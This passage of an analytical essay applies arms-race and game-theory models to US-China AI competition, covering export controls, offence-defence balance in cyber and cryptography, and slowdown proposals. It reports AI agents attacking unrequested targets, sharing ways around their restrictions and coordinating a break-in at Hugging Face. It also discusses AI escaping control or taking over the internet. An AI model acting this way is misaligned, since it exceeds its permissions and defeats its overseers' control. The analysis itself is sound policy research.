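Governments can overrule companies, which is the best reason for keeping states in the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking capabilities, and by early July it had removed them. *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD, reports that Beijing was then considering similar controls on Chinese models. According to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered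 Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), by August China was moving towards a system in which companies could release basic models freely, the most advanced models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside the country.

These measures would restrain companies, unlike a state's order for more battleships, but they show that each government can change the coefficients of the companies on its territory. Weapons programmes also had mixed motives. The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that states can become locked in competitions driven as much by domestic pressure as by geopolitical need, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which summarises an anthology of essays.

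### Denial

Export controls let a state slow its rival's accumulation directly. In the unstable race with k = l = 0.5, α = β = 0.4 and grievances of 10, suppose the first state's controls cut the second state's reaction coefficient, l, to 0.2. Then αβ (0.16) exceeds kl (0.10), so the race is stable. It settles at 150 units for the state that imposes the controls and 100 for its target.

This depends on how the target responds. Its reaction coefficient, l, is the strength of the response it wants multiplied by the share it can carry out, which the controls in the example limit to 40 per cent. The race is stable while l is below 0.32. If the controls alarmed the target enough to raise the response it wants from 0.5 to more than 0.8, they would no longer stabilise the race, though they would still slow it unless the wanted response rose above 1.25.

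China has responded to the chip controls partly by means other than buying or making chips. Cheung and Wang describe its support for open-weight models as a deliberate response to constraints. Open models help offset China's shortage of compute and give domestic chipmakers something to design for. Leading Chinese AI founders say the shortage leaves China about two years behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. The two-year estimate, which is longer than most estimates based on test scores, suggests that the controls have held China back. The turn to open models and efficient methods suggests that they have also prompted more effort, but this evidence does not show whether that effort has grown by the 60 per cent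 that the example would require.

Controls on an input also work only until the target can replace it. Clancy and Naugle point out that countries need different amounts of time to add electricity, water and other inputs, which affects which input a rival would choose to block.

Denial is less effective if accumulation finances itself. With α = 0.4 and r = 0.5, each side grows by 10 per cent a year even if both reaction coefficients are zero, so a policy that only weakened the target's reaction would not stop this growth. Controls would have to reduce the target's revenue, for example by leaving its companies too few chips to serve their customers.

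### Increasing returns

The changes described so far keep the equations linear. In *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, Brito and Intriligator (1999) challenged that assumption and wanted a new model to replace Richardson's. They argued that computers, software and electronics had given weapons production increasing returns to scale, so that doubling the effort more than doubles the output. Software is the clearest case, since it is expensive to write but very cheap to copy.

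With straight lines there is normally one resting point. With increasing returns there can be several. Suppose that two identical states always have the same level of arms, x. Each loses 0.4x a year to fatigue and adds

10 + 126x²/(x² + 32,000)

The second part grows faster than x while programmes are small and levels off when they are very large.

| Level on each side | Added per year | Lost per year | What happens |
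|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.6 | 8 | Both grow |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | Both stay at 40 |
| 70 | 26.7 | 28 | Both shrink |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | Threshold |
| 150 | 62 | 60 | Both grow |
| 200 | 80 | 80 | Both stay at 200 |
| 250 | 93.3 | 100 | Both shrink |

The two states can settle at 40 or at 200. The balance between them is the same at either level, but both are better off at 40 because it costs each a fifth as much to maintain.

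This means arms control can achieve more than in Richardson's stable race, where states that disarm without settling their grievances build back up to the old level. Here, a treaty that cut both sides from 200 to 90 would need no further enforcement, because their arms would keep falling to 40. A cut to 110 would be too small to last, and both sides would return to 200 even if they had complied with the treaty.

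Brito and Intriligator also expected rivals to specialise and trade weapons with each other, and third countries to sell to both. This fits AI fairly well. Nvidia has sold AI chips to Chinese customers, and Americans can download Chinese open-weight models. Richardson treated exports to a rival as cooperation and subtracted them from arms, but an exported chip can also add to the rival's capability.

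According to Smith, increasing returns push the weaker side towards different technologies. The hope of winning an AI race for good also rests on increasing returns. These returns come from the low cost of copying software, but that low cost also helps a follower obtain the leader's methods, so it can erode a lead as well as build one. It is unknown whether AI has a threshold like the one at 100 in the example, and a steady rise in spending would not show whether it does.

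### A system that may threaten its owner

Richardson assumed that a state's own arms restrain it only through their cost. Many researchers think advanced AI could also escape its owner's control. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI competition to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She argues that people can race even when speed doesn't benefit them, and that others should not take their haste as proof that it does.

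*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is what game theory calls a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It gives the example of a state that estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system in a way that threatens human survival.

A numerical example shows when such a risk changes the game. With the rankings of the prisoner's dilemma as payoffs, a state gets 4 for building alone, 3 if neither state builds, 2 if both do and 1 if only its rival builds. Each system also has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that gives both states a payoff of −C instead. If the rival refrains, building has an expected payoff of 3.6 − 0.1C, which is less than the 3 from refraining when C is above 6. If the rival builds, the expected payoff is 1.62 − 0.19C for building and 0.9 − 0.1C for refraining, so building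 is better only when C is below 8.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 6 and a stag hunt when it is between 6 and 8. Above 8, a state does best to refrain whatever its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, the game changes in a similar sequence as the risk of disaster rises. They also find that faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier but does not guarantee it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, it is still an equilibrium for both to race if the danger is low enough.

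The upper limit of 8 holds only if the second system adds a risk of its own. If one system already creates all the danger there is, it is always better to match a rival that builds, however bad the catastrophe would be. The same is true if leaders consider falling behind as bad as the catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Danger therefore does not end a race by itself, but it can make an agreement worth keeping for both sides.

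In Richardson's equations, a danger that grows with a state's own capability adds to fatigue if leaders believe in it. In the race with k = l = 0.5 and α = β = 0.4, the danger would have to raise fatigue above 0.5 on both sides to restore stability. If leaders do not believe in the danger, the equations do not change. The equations describe what states do, so they can still fit a race exactly when it harms every state in it.

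### What survives of the model

For two equally matched rivals with the same coefficients, revenue and spillover together give a long-run growth rate of

k + r − α

Spillover drops out because neither side has anything to copy. The formula keeps Richardson's central idea that a race runs away when the forces driving it outweigh those restraining it. His stability condition also still applies, with net fatigue in place of fatigue and the added requirement that the two net fatigue coefficients add up to more than zero. The constant g remains too, though in AI it would largely represent commercial and scientific ambition.

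The identification problem also remains. If α is 0.4 and both sides grow by 10 per cent a year, k could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on r. If returns increase, the model no longer has a single resting point. The coefficients also do not stay fixed, because r changes with demand, s with the leading companies' security and l with another government's licensing rules. A change in any of these coefficients could make a stable race unstable, or the reverse, before researchers had enough years of data to estimate the old values.

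## Offence, defence and distinguishability in AI

Two states that want only security can still end up in an arms race. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that whether they do depends heavily on two variables. The first is the offence–defence balance, or whether existing technology makes it easier or cheaper to attack or to defend. The second is distinguishability, or whether others can tell a defensive capability or posture from an offensive one.

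Both variables fit into Richardson's equations. The race dies down if each side can offset a unit of its rival's forces with half a unit of its own, but escalates without limit if each needs one and a half units. Distinguishability affects whether the rival responds. Fixed coastal guns cannot be used to invade anyone, so a neighbour that recognises them as defensive has no reason to react.

Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

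| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| Offence and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; others get warning | Safest |

The worst combination is when offence has the advantage and looks like defence, because a peaceful state then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and its purchases can't reassure its rival. It also can't wait for clear evidence of a threat, because a short war would be over before its factories delivered new weapons. In a crisis, both sides have a reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. He thought that for most of history defence usually had the advantage but was hard to tell from offence, because the armies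 and mobile guns that support a fortress can also support an attack.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. The ability to retaliate deters attack about as well as a strong defence would, so weapons that could weaken the other side's retaliation count as offensive, whether they destroy its missiles or shield a state's own cities.

Jervis's ranking is open to dispute. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage. In that case, they need large forces to deter attacks, and the wars that still occur are big. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and cheaper.

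### Defining and measuring the balance

Critics say that the offence–defence balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Jervis himself used it to mean both the amount a state must spend to offset each dollar of attacking forces and the advantage of striking first with the forces both sides already have. A technology can favour defenders in one sense and attackers in the other.

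Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, replied to both criticisms. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 billion of forces to defeat $1 billion of defences, the balance is three to one. They treated the advantage of striking first separately, and argued that critics had exaggerated how hard the ratio is to measure.

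A good definition of the offence-defence balance does not help if leaders misjudge which side has the advantage. Prussia's quick victories in the 1860s and in 1870 led European governments to expect that the next war would also be short and won by the attacker. In 1914 they rushed to mobilise and attack, and then machine guns and trenches stopped their armies. Jervis argued that if the governments had understood the power of the defence, each army would have rushed to its own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. Because of that war, Britain and France expected another stalemate in 1939, but Germany defeated France the next year.

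Van Evera (1998) argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. In 1914 conquest was hard, but leaders thought it was easy. What leaders believe about the offence-defence balance helps to predict whether they start a war, though the war's course depends partly on the actual balance. Governments could misjudge AI just as badly, and they have much less experience of it than the generals of 1914 had of artillery.

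### Why more investment might favour defenders

The balance may also change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that an attacker spending $3 million might defeat a defender spending $1 million, even if an attacker spending $6 million would not defeat a defender spending $2 million. They think this matters for AI because AI makes it cheap to scale up things that armies and hackers already do, such as launching drones or searching software for flaws.

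Their main example is the zero day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four of them. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so on average the attacker is left with

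A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The table gives the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption, so that the defender manages to fix only half of what it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's usable flaws | If the defender fixes only half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
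| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle column, better searching first helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side finds five flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who has few left to find. In the last column, better searching helps the attacker throughout. Whether AI tools for finding flaws end up favouring defenders may therefore depend less on the tools than on how quickly organisations can repair working systems without breaking them.

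The shift also requires the flaws to run out. If the system doubles in size, its flaws increase from 10 to 20, and each side finds ten instead of five, then the number the attacker finds and the defender misses doubles on average, from 2.5 to 5. Defenders gain only if they search faster than programmers add new flaws, and AI speeds up programming as well as searching.

Attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, and an attacker gains nothing from a flaw the defender has already fixed. This helps defenders from the start, which is why Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

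Ground invasions follow the same pattern in their model. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for at most ten divisions, and each defending division can wear down two attacking ones. If both sides have 20 divisions, the defender can put two at each point, but the attacker can surprise it by sending ten to each of two points, and 12 of them break through. If both sides have 50, the defender can put five at each point, which is enough to stop the most an attacker can send there.

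Missile defence probably never reaches this stage. If each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its missile, then on average five missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 50 get through when 100 face 100. To close every gap, a defender would need so many interceptors in the sky that they would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might do better against a swarm of attacking drones, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

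### Attackers who adapt

*The Adversarial Discount*, the cybersecurity model from May 2026, suggests the opposite. Its arms race ratio is the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI divided by the effect of one more unit of the defender's, and this ratio rises as the defender invests more.

Let d be the defender's investment and a the attacker's. The function h(a) measures how strong the attacks are, δ(a) measures how much good each unit of defence still does, and s measures how much the defender can observe. Attackers' AI raises h and lowers δ. The ratio is

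R = h′(1 + δds)/(hδs) + |δ′|d/δ

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change with a. The first term comes from stronger attacks. The second comes from attackers learning to get around the defences, and it is zero if there are no defences to get around. Both terms grow with d.

For example, suppose the attacker has not yet invested and that h = δ = s = 1, h′ = 0.5 and δ′ = −0.3. The ratio is then 0.5 + 0.8d. It starts at 0.5, in the defender's favour, and one unit of defensive investment raises it to 1.3.

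The investment still makes the defender safer. If the chance of a break-in started at 20 per cent, that unit of investment cuts it to about 11 per cent. It also makes a further unit of attack slightly less effective, at 6.4 percentage points instead of 8. The ratio rises because the value of a further unit of defence falls much more, from 16 points to about 5. A high ratio can therefore mean that a defender has already bought the most useful protection.

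The model's results differ more seriously from Garfinkel and Dafoe's when both sides invest. The numbers above fit an attack strength of √(1 + a) and an effectiveness of 1/(1 + 0.3a) for each unit of defence. With these functions, the chance of a break-in falls from 20 to 16 per cent if both sides invest 2 units, but rises to 23 per cent at 20 units each and 37 per cent at 100. Growth in investment favours the defender first and the attacker later, the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern.

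The two models differ because one assumes that attackers eventually run out of ways into a system, while the other lets them keep adapting. The first assumption may well hold for flaws in a finished program, but it may not hold for tricks that persuade employees to hand over a password.

*The Adversarial Discount* offers defenders a remedy, which is to use what they learn on one system to protect the others. An attack on a company's email, for instance, might help it recognise one on its cloud accounts. Suppose the company has ten systems to protect and spreads its attention evenly across them. With the numbers above, the ratio before anyone invests is 5 if the company connects nothing, 0.9 if half of what it learns on one system helps with the others, and 0.5 if all of it does, the same as for a company with a single system.

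Organisations could gain more by sharing information, but each would bear all the downsides of sharing and get only part of the benefit, so they probably share too little. Hostile states have even less reason to share. The model is also not based on data and takes the degree of sharing as given, so it cannot show whether the real ratio is above or below one.

### The evidence of December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's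 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network. AISI has also noted that its test networks have lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms, both of which a hacker attacking a real company has to avoid.

The test is strong evidence that skilled attacks have become cheap, but much weaker evidence about the offence–defence balance, which compares the attacker's costs with the defender's. AISI held the defences fixed and measured only the attack. To measure the balance, AISI could give a defending team the same model and a budget, let the team search the network for flaws and repair them first, then measure how much the attacker has to spend. Repeating this with larger budgets on both sides would test Garfinkel and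 Dafoe's prediction directly.

A company could also run the same $50 search on its own network and close any routes it finds. Defenders are starting to use models this way. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes work on applying frontier models to cyber defence across the public sector. In response to the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

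Defenders who get a new model first have limited time to use this advantage. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which attackers can run without safeguards, were six to ten months behind the best models. It has since found a smaller gap, though it warned that the smaller gap did not predict whether open models would match the most recent advances. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old software may get little benefit from a six-month head start.

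The other evidence from December 2026 concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government first, and did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said that the public was in no immediate danger and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

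A weakness of this kind can help an attacker far more than an ordinary software flaw, because it may affect every system that uses the same algorithm. Defenders can switch to the newer standards, but they have to replace the old algorithm everywhere, and even the two companies expect this to take until the first half of 2027. If the weakness affects encryption, an attacker who recorded messages before the switch could still read them afterwards.

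The statement does not include what an attack would cost or whether anyone else could carry one out, so it cannot show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, even in cryptography. Two companies found weaknesses at about the same time, which suggests that others will too. These companies chose to warn defenders, but an intelligence agency might have kept the same weaknesses secret.

Secret software flaws also create a reason to strike early, which is the second of Jervis's two meanings of offensive advantage. A secret flaw becomes useless once the defender fixes it, whereas a missile in a protected silo will still work next year. A state that expects its rival to get better at finding flaws may therefore decide to use the ones it knows about before they are fixed. The prospect of stronger defence could make attacks more likely in the months before it arrives.

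### What outsiders can see

Some parts of an AI programme are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and foreign governments can roughly estimate a country's compute from chip sales and company accounts.

Overhead images of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing. A cluster that trains a model for customers looks much the same as one that trains a model for a spy agency. Outsiders also have to rely on a company's own account of what its unreleased models can do. Photographs of Anthropic's and OpenAI's data centres would not have revealed that the companies had models that could find flaws in widely used cryptography.

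AI is distinguishable in Jervis's sense only if a rival can tell whether chips are for offence or defence, so being able to count them is not enough. Interwar disarmament experts tried to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones by asking whether a weapon could move, since a tank could invade but a fixed gun could only defend. This test fails for AI because a model running in a fixed data centre can attack a network on another continent.

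The quantity of arms can also be evidence of a state's aims. Jervis thought that when defence has the advantage, a state that arms well beyond its needs gives some evidence of hostile aims. Very large investment in AI is weaker evidence because companies can earn money from it. A government that wanted compute for attack could cite the same commercial demand as one that did not.

The models themselves are the hardest to classify as offensive or defensive, because a model that finds flaws for a defender to repair can also find them for an attacker to use. Companies add safeguards to block harmful requests, but AISI's test shows that a foreign government can rely on them very little, since the developer can turn them off for a trusted user without any visible change. If a state promises to use its models only for defence, its rival has to take that on trust, because it cannot check whether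 the safeguards are on.

Some protective measures are easy to distinguish from offensive ones. A country that repairs its software, keeps offline backups or moves to newer cryptographic standards threatens nobody directly. Outsiders can often check the move to new standards, because many internet servers reveal which cryptography they support. These measures are AI's closest equivalent to coastal guns. They do not prove that a state is peaceful, since an aggressor also wants protection from retaliation. Hitler, for example, fortified Germany's western border partly so that he could act more freely in central Europe.

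*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a dispute among scholars over how much anyone can learn from such choices. Defensive realists think that a state's military posture may reveal its intentions, while offensive realists reply that aggressors have every reason to disguise theirs. AI strengthens the offensive realists' case because much of the disguise takes no effort. A company can truthfully call its best hacking model a coding assistant, whereas Germany could not have passed its tanks off as tractors for long.

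### Which combination fits which domain

AI has no single offence–defence balance, because it affects several kinds of conflict. The table places each kind of conflict in the nearest of Jervis's four combinations.

| Domain | Who has the advantage | Does offence look different from defence? | Nearest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | Probably attackers, where repairs are slow | No | The most dangerous |
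| Cryptography | Attackers until systems switch, then probably defenders | Research does not; replacing algorithms does | The most dangerous, until the switch |
| Missiles and drone swarms | Attackers against missile defence; unclear for drones | Sometimes, by range | Uncertain |
| Holding territory | Usually defenders, when forces are large | Usually not | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe |
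| Nuclear retaliation | The equivalent of defenders, while enough missiles would survive | Partly | The safest, for missiles on submarines |

The first row has the best evidence, but it is still a judgement. Attacks have become much cheaper, and repairs depend on organisations that cannot change their systems quickly. But a well-run company that searches its own network with the latest models may already be in a stronger position than its attackers. The claim that offence and defence look alike is firmer than the claim that offence has the advantage, because it does not depend on how good the models are.

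In cryptography, the danger should pass as organisations adopt the newer standards, unless AI finds weaknesses in those too. Systems that nobody updates will remain vulnerable.

Defenders of territory usually have an advantage because of cover, obstacles and the limited room at the front, and cheap software removes none of these. AI could still help an attacker blind the defender's sensors or disrupt its communications before an invasion, so an attacker's advantage in cyberspace could carry over to land.

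AI could also upset nuclear deterrence by helping to find submarines. Missiles at sea are reassuring because they are hard to locate and cannot easily destroy the other side's missiles at sea. If AI could detect submarines through the noise of the ocean, whichever side fired first would have the advantage. A state might build such a system only to protect its shipping from attack submarines, but its rival would have to guess whether it could also find submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

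## Spiral and deterrence arguments about the US–China AI contest

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

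His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could take this time without giving up the American lead.

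Amodei also wants to keep China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington in the essay to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. His reason is the nature of China's government. In January he described China as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, and as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he rejected a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

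Amodei's view of China follows the deterrence model, in which a rival takes advantage of weakness and reassurance is useless. But he also thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to race recklessly even if China made no progress, so he seems to prefer that both countries slow down. The United States would then have stag hunt preferences, while China would have prisoner's dilemma preferences and race whatever the United States did. A promise of restraint achieves little with such a rival, which explains why he relies on chip controls and verification.

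Critics attack the plan from both sides. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thinks it gives up too much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

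According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. This seems to fit the spiral model, since a proposal meant partly to reduce a shared danger alarmed the rival. But the essay does call for keeping China behind, so the Chinese critics had not misread it.

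In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that makes it permanently second. He concludes that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual agreement. If Salib is right, China would rather race than accept the kind of slowdown that Amodei proposes, no matter how well inspectors could verify it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

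*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states should deter one another from using AI to seek dominance. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. A CAIS policy submission lists the strategy's three pillars as nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. Nonproliferation includes export controls and technology that verifies where advanced chips are.

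"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through superintelligence can sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should try. States would still compete over chips, military uses of AI and economic growth.

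A threat of sabotage could deter a state from making a lone bid even if the sabotage might fail, provided that the state believes its rival would carry out the threat. Suppose the payoffs are the rankings from the prisoner's dilemma, so that a state gets 4 from a successful bid that its rival does not match, 3 if neither makes a bid, and 1 if sabotage ruins its bid. If sabotage succeeds with probability z, the bid is worth 4 − 3z on average, which is less than 3 when z is above one third.

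Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, but this strategy requires a state to attack first, based on what it knows about an unfinished system. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that observing rivals' progress would be harder than the strategy assumes. A government might bomb a data centre that was only serving customers, or learn too late of a real bid.

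### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman treat the same threat of attack as a reason not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to build superintelligence first: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

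Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage is decisive only if it arrives too suddenly for other states to catch up and is large enough to defeat nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival that expected the United States to build an AI system this powerful would fear for its survival and might attack before the system was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy probably impossible for a project of this scale. If rivals think they can still win, the United States might lose the race.

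They add that a system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and that control would be hardest if its abilities grew very quickly. They also warn that even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, which makes the game a stag hunt.

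The argument works against anyone who holds both assumptions, but someone who expects AI to add to military power gradually can reject the first and still want to stay ahead. A rival government may also care less about some of the dangers. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has no liberal democracy to lose, though it might fear being displaced by whoever controlled the system.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the economy. This is more plausible for the kind of project they imagined, a government effort like the Manhattan Project. But by late 2026 private companies were developing the most advanced models in data centres that also served paying customers.

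Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that outsiders could verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy AI. If restraint were the best choice whatever the rival did, a state would not need to verify the rival's compliance for its own protection. The emphasis on verification therefore suggests that the game is a stag hunt, or a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each state can detect cheating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

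### Racing while cooperating on safety

Two governments can also refuse to slow down and still cooperate on safety. President Trump takes roughly this position. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposes global rules on AI but has agreed to a channel for discussing AI incidents with China.

Speed and safety are separate decisions for the United States and China. The two states would be in deadlock over speed if each preferred a race to mutual restraint, perhaps because AI brings in money and their leaders consider the danger small. They might still share a safety interest in learning quickly that an attack came from an AI system that had escaped its owner's control and not from the other government. Neither would have to slow its own research to benefit, just as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow did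 not require either side to give up a missile.

*U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary by Imran Khalid, supports cooperation by citing two recent accidents that involved no Chinese model or laboratory. In the first, OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on an abandoned German website, sharing ways around their restrictions. In a later incident, nearly 700 of them coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An American lead would not have prevented these accidents, but the accidents do not show that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

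### The game behind each argument

The table shows the rankings each argument implies, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first and the Chinese second. Most are inferred, because few of the arguments include explicit rankings. For *Superintelligence Strategy*, slowing means giving up a bid for dominance, and the rankings assume that the threat of sabotage is credible. The rankings for Salib assume a deal that leaves China behind.

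| Argument | Both slow | Only the US slows | Only China slows | Neither slows | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states would break a moratorium | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Amodei | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Stag hunt for the US, prisoner's dilemma for China |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |
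| *The Manhattan Trap*; Martin and Kelly | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | Stag hunt |
| Salib | 4, 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 3 | Stag hunt for the US, deadlock for China |
| Race, but cooperate on safety | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | Deadlock on speed |

In every argument except that of *Superintelligence Strategy*, slowing down alone is the worst outcome for the United States. The most common objection to a moratorium therefore does little to show which game the two countries are in. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", but someone who thinks the contest is a stag hunt could agree. The disagreement is over whether each state would keep to a moratorium if the other did too, and whether it would want one at all.

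### Beliefs that change the game

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive different games from a single model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make development as safe as possible. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome also depends on how far one state is ahead, how uncertain the technology is, how much the winner gains over the loser (W), and how bad losing control would be (C). A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state.

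A simplified version with invented numbers shows what these beliefs do. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, but a state that races beats one that pauses nine times out of ten. The only system that can cause a catastrophe is the winner's, and only if the winner raced. If W is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, two states that both pause get 0.5 each on average. A state that races alone gets

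0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 when a catastrophe is more than about twice as bad as winning is good (C above about 2). The table gives this threshold and the one above which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Winner's advantage (W) | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Pausing is always best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | C below 2.0 | 2.0 to 21.7 | Above 21.7 |
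| 15% | 0.5 | C below 0.5 | 0.5 to 10.3 | Above 10.3 |
| 5% | 1 | C below 7.9 | 7.9 to 75 | Above 75 |
| 5% | 0.5 | C below 3.4 | 3.4 to 37 | Above 37 |

Restraint is easier if a lead seems less decisive and harder if racing seems less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman think these two beliefs should go together, because the sudden leap that would make superintelligence decisive is also the one most likely to escape control. If they are right, the relevant comparison is between the first and last rows. The threshold for a stag hunt is lower in the first row, where the prize is greater, so anyone who expects AI to be both decisive and dangerous has more reason to want mutual restraint.

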